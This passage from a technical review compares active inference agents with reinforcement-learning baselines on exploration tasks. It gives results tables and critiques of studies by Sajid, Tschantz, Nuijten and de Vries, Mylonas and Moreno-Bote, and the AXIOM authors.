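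| Agent | Frisbee stays put | Frisbee moves five times |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0.1 | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, ε falling from 1 to 0 | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian model-based RL | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, without a model. The Bayesian agent learns a model, including how likely each square is to hold the reward.

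The active inference agent led in the second version because of its model. The researchers gave it two hypotheses, "frisbee on square 6, hole on square 8" and the reverse, so it could infer from one fall that the two had swapped. An agent with those hypotheses would guess wrong in half of its first episodes and fail once after each swap. Its average score would be 98.9, which is what the active inference agent scored. The Bayesian RL agent treated the reward probability of each square as fixed, so after a swap it needed enough new evidence to outweigh all the old, which took longer each time. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian RL agent with explicit beliefs about the context might do as well.

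The information terms made little difference in this task. Falling into the hole reveals as much as finding the frisbee, and no square gives a clue in advance, so an agent that maximised only the score would also have to guess once and remember the answer.

The Bayesian RL baseline was also weaker than its label, Thompson sampling, suggests. The agent draws 50 models, solves each one and averages the resulting action values, which removes most of the variation that makes Thompson sampling explore.

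In another test, Sajid and colleagues removed the reward. The Q-learning agent circled until time ran out. The Bayesian RL agent reached the frisbee in 40% of episodes, taking 9.17 moves on average, and the active inference agent reached it in 44%, taking 8.67. The researchers interpret this as continued exploration. But an agent that picked every move at random on this grid would reach the frisbee 39% of the time and take 9.2 moves on average, so the Bayesian agent was probably moving at random, and the active inference agent did only slightly better than that.

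The evidence of directed exploration is better in a run where the active inference agent had no preferences and had to learn what it would observe on each square. Its first route did not revisit any square. When it could also learn its preferences from experience, it kept falling into the hole, came to prefer holes, and after five trials went straight to the hole.

Some early tests come closer to isolating the effect of the objective. Sajid and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Maell Cullen and colleagues in the video game Doom, where an active inference agent did better than the same agent without epistemic value. Dimitrije Marković and colleagues (2021) compared active inference on slot-machine problems with two strong RL methods, Bayesian upper confidence bounds and optimistic Thompson sampling. The active inference agent was inefficient in the long run when payout rates stayed fixed,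 but did substantially better than both RL methods when the best machine changed occasionally. Its inefficiency with fixed rates fits Kandemir and Çelikok's finding that novelty fades too quickly for the agent to correct an unlucky estimate. When the machines keep changing, the agent keeps becoming uncertain again, so it has reason to keep exploring.

Tschantz and colleagues moved to continuous control in 2020 with an agent that minimises the free energy of the expected future. Its baselines differed from task to task:

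| Task | Reward | Baselines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | only at the goal | same agent without information gain; same agent seeking high-variance predictions | solved in the first episode, while the baselines on average failed |
| Cup Catch (swing a ball into a cup) | only on a catch | the same two | all similar, after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah (make a two-legged robot run or flip) | at every step | soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | substantially higher reward |
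| Ant Maze (a four-legged robot explores a maze) | none | random actions | substantially more of the maze covered |

The mountain car result is evidence that the objective improves exploration, because the baselines used the same model and search. The agent visited almost the whole range of positions and speeds, while the reward-only agent stayed in the region that random actions can reach. In Cup Catch, random movement is enough to find the reward, so the information gain made no difference. The Half Cheetah result provides little evidence about exploration, because soft actor-critic has no model and typically needs far more data, and the researchers didn't run the reward-only version of their own agent on that task. Random actions are an easy baseline to beat in a maze. The tests used only four or five random seeds.

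### Four tasks with a learned model

*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, by Wouter Nuijten and Bert de Vries, reports the most thorough comparison. Their agent starts with random neural networks and no data, learns a model, and plans by gradient descent through that model.

The four tasks are classic control problems. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, drive a car up a hill (mountain car), swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line (acrobot), and move a cart so that a hanging pole swings up and stays balanced. In each task, the agent starts at rest at the bottom and has to build up energy by moving back and forth. The reward is about −6.9 everywhere except near the goal, where it rises to 0, so it doesn't guide the agent until the agent is close to the goal.

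The agent's rivals were:

- PETS, which searches over action sequences with an ensemble of neural networks
- PETS with a bonus for disagreement within the ensemble, with the weight chosen separately for each task from 0, 0.1, 1 and 10
- MBPO, which learns a similar ensemble and trains a policy on short simulated experiences
- soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from real experience alone
- the same active inference agent without its information terms, which therefore maximises expected reward

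Each method ran for 10 episodes of 300 to 500 steps on each task, with 10 random seeds. The table shows the percentage of steps spent in the goal region during the tenth episode.

| Task | Full agent | No information terms | PETS | PETS + tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 21 | 0 | 32 |
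| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 8 | 5 |

The best bonus weight for PETS was 10 on the pendulum, 1 on the mountain car, 0.1 on the acrobot and 0 on the cart-pole, so the last two PETS entries in the cart-pole row are the same agent. The table includes SAC as a reference point, since nobody expects a model-free method to solve these tasks in 3,000 to 5,000 steps.

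The mountain car row doesn't measure control. Episodes usually end when the car reaches the goal, but Nuijten and de Vries let them continue. A car that passes the hilltop rolls against the right-hand edge and stays in the goal region unless it drives back. Random actions get it there in 72% of episodes. The full agent did worse in its tenth episode than in its second (38% of steps against 66%) because its preference peaks on the slope just below the hilltop, and it was trying to stop there.

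The researchers had planned to count successes, but switched to the percentage of steps after the runs because random actions met their success criterion for the acrobot in most episodes. By the original count, the full agent succeeded with all ten seeds on every task, while PETS with its bonus succeeded with 3 on the pendulum, 6 on the mountain car, 9 on the acrobot and 3 on the cart-pole. After ten more seeds, the full agent had succeeded with all 20 on both the mountain car and the acrobot, compared with 10 and 18 for PETS with its bonus. The acrobot counts are too close to separate the agents. The agents therefore differ clearly on the acrobot only by percentage of steps, and on the mountain car only by count. On the pendulum and cart-pole, they differ clearly by both measures.

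The agent also kept what it learned. Over the last ten episodes of 100-episode runs, it spent 82% of its steps in the goal region on the pendulum, 90% on the cart-pole and 28% on the acrobot.

### Which part of the agent makes the difference?

The second column of the table shows the effect of removing only the information terms from the agent's objective. Without them, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three tasks. By then it had visited 26% of a grid of the pendulum's possible angles and speeds, compared with 58% for the full agent. For the acrobot, the figures were 0.2% and 17%.

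On the cart-pole, random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. The full agent and the version without information terms therefore both encountered the goal early and scored 89%. With a reward that rises steadily towards the goal, the version without information terms succeeded with every seed on both the pendulum and the cart-pole, while the full agent succeeded with 10 seeds on the pendulum and 9 on the cart-pole. The information terms matter when the agent has no other way to find the reward.

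The version without the information-gain terms is a very weak explorer. When the goal lies beyond its 40-step horizon, nothing guides its plan and it stays near the start. It also adds no randomness to its actions. Random actions did better than this agent on all three tasks. On the mountain car, the agent reached the goal with five of ten seeds in the first episode, while its model was still random, but never after the second episode. This result shows that the planner needs some way to explore. Showing that information gain is a particularly good one would require testing the same planner with an alternative, such as random noise or a count bonus.

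PETS with an information bonus comes closest to that test, and its results are good evidence for information-seeking in general. Adding the bonus raised PETS from 0% to 27% on the pendulum and from 3% to 13% on the acrobot. Expected free energy also amounts to expected reward plus an information bonus, so the pendulum gap between 27% for PETS and 75% for the active inference agent probably comes more from how the agents model the task and search for plans than from the choice between active inference and RL.

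The cart-pole provides a direct estimate of how much those things matter. PETS and the agent without information terms both maximise expected reward, yet PETS scored 42% and the other agent 89%. At least four differences could explain this gap:

- PETS plans 25 steps ahead instead of 40.
- It samples action sequences, while the other agent improves its plan by gradient descent and lets later actions depend on the simulated state.
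- It retrains its model after each episode, while the other agent does so every 100 steps.
- It estimates uncertainty from five networks instead of from the last layer of one.

Nuijten and de Vries also gave PETS smaller networks than its published version uses, to match their own. They didn't test these differences separately.

The retraining schedule could matter a lot for exploration. On the mountain car, the full agent first reached the goal after a median of 284 steps, and it had refitted its model two or three times by then. PETS can't use anything it learns during its first episode until that episode ends.

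Measurements of the information gain show that the agent moved from exploration to exploitation without a schedule. After one episode on the pendulum, the median gain about the dynamics was 0.038 nats in regions the agent had visited and 0.105 nats in regions it hadn't. The agent then went to the unvisited high-speed regions, where it could add energy to the swing. By the tenth episode, the information terms contributed only about 0.03 nats per step, while the preference term started at 6.9 nats and fell to zero within 160 steps as the pendulum came upright.

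### How sensitive is the agent to its preference scale?

Nuijten and de Vries varied the preference scale on three of the tasks by multiplying the information terms by a weight τ, which is equivalent to dividing the log-preferences by τ. They used six seeds for each value of τ and predicted in advance that τ = 1, the setting in their main experiment, would be among the best on every task. The table shows the percentage of steps in the goal region, with the number of successful seeds in brackets.

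| τ | Log-preference gap between goal and elsewhere | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | information has no weight | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 89 (6) |
| 0.1 | 69 nats | 79 (6) | 30 (6) | 85 (6) |
| 0.3 | 23 nats | 80 (6) | 47 (6) | 88 (6) |
| 1 | 6.9 nats | 71 (6) | 33 (6) | 90 (6) |
| 3 | 2.3 nats | 66 (5) | 28 (6) | 77 (5) |
| 10 | 0.7 nats | 53 (4) | 40 (6) | 52 (2) |

Every weight on the information term from 0.1 to 1 worked with every seed. At higher weights, some agents kept exploring when they should have been balancing the pendulum or the cart-pole. Low weights probably work because all plans have the same expected preference far from the goal, so even a tiny information term decides between them. Once the goal is within reach, the preference for reaching it outweighs the information term. A task with small rewards along the way would be a harder test of low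 weights, because those rewards could outweigh a weak information term.

PETS was more sensitive to its bonus weight. The weights of 1 and 10 that suited the mountain car and the pendulum made it fail on the cart-pole with all six seeds. This suggests that expected free energy is easier to tune, but the researchers call the comparison indirect because they didn't run PETS over the same range and the two agents differ in other ways.

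They describe the study as a proof of concept, with several limits. They gave the agent the same reward function they gave PETS and MBPO, so it had to learn how its environment works but not what counts as success. Each observation contained only two to six numbers, while a camera image contains thousands.

The learned model also failed on a version of the cart-pole with walls close to the cart, where no method succeeded with any of six seeds. The active inference agent's model assumes smooth motion with the same amount of noise everywhere, so it can't represent a cart hitting a wall. Collisions made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in the cart's predicted speed. Seeking information about a part of the world doesn't help if the model can't learn it.

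### When information keeps an agent in one place

Seeking information doesn't always make an agent travel widely. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put agents in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15, and an agent that runs out dies. A source with food empties with probability 0.2 per step, and an empty one refills with the same probability. The agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it.

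One study compared closed-loop active inference with the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to keep its future actions as varied as possible. A dead agent can't act, so this agent avoids death without having any preference for food. Both agents used the same model and beliefs, and computed their behaviour by value iteration, a form of dynamic programming. Only their objectives differed, so this comparison isolates the effect of the objective better than most.

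An active inference agent that always took the best-scoring action stayed near one of the two food sources, while the occupancy agent moved between them. More random choices made the active inference agent roam more but die sooner. As the researchers raised the inverse temperature from 0.5 to 10, making its choices less random, the entropy of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, roughly the difference between spreading its time evenly over 15 squares and over 2. At an inverse temperature of 0.8, the two agents lived about equally long and chose their actions with similar randomness, but the occupancy agent moved between the sources 13.3 times per 1,000 steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. No setting made the active inference agent switch as often as the occupancy agent. An agent maximising empowerment, a measure of how much its actions influence what it will observe, also stayed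 near one source.

Information gain explains much of why the active inference agent stayed put. An agent on a source knows whether it has food, but this may change by the next step, so looking again is worth 0.500 nats. Staying for eight steps therefore yields about 4 nats, while walking to the other corner, which also takes eight steps, yields at most 0.693 nats, all of it on arrival. The version of expected free energy that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote use also favours staying. It adds 0.693 nats of ambiguity for each source whose signal is pure noise, so standing on a source avoids that amount at every step, even when the agent already knows what it will find.

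The experiment measures how widely an agent ranges, so it doesn't show that the occupancy agent explores better in every sense. Both agents know the model of this world from the start, so neither learns anything lasting by travelling. How widely an active inference agent ranges depends on where the uncertainty is. The researchers expect such an agent to range more widely if the uncertainty is spread over many places, but they haven't tested this.

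In some games, information-seeking lowers the score. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes an active inference agent that learns simple video games from their images. Its model assumes that a scene consists of objects that move along smooth paths and occasionally interact. The paper compares the agent, on ten games designed by its authors, with two leading RL agents, BBF, which is model-free, and DreamerV3, which learns a model. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game, and scores were averaged over ten seeds.

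| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

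The researchers report that AXIOM matches or beats both RL agents on every game, but while it beats both on six games, its average is lower than both of theirs on Cross and Drive. Without the information term, AXIOM beats both agents on nine games and does better than the full version on eight of the ten. Many of the differences between the two versions are smaller than the variation between seeds, though the one on Drive is not. The researchers say the information term drew the agent to states that taught it a lot but carried penalties.

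AXIOM's advantage over BBF and DreamerV3 comes mainly from its assumptions about objects, which let it learn a game from little data. On the games where BBF and DreamerV3 were no better than chance at 10,000 steps, they improve with more steps. The games were also a poor test of exploration, since the researchers designed them so that learning wouldn't depend on it. AXIOM also uses an exploration weight. Its planner adds predicted reward to 0.1 times the information gain, and also tries random action sequences.

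AXIOM, the agent that plans with expected free energy in a learned model, and the food-source agents all ran on small problems that the researchers built or adapted. None of them has a score comparable with published RL results on Atari games or on MuJoCo, a set of simulated-robot tasks common in RL research. *AXIOM* leaves Atari to future work because its built-in assumptions would not yet cover games that complex. The closest result is the 2020 Half Cheetah test, which did not test the agent without information gain.
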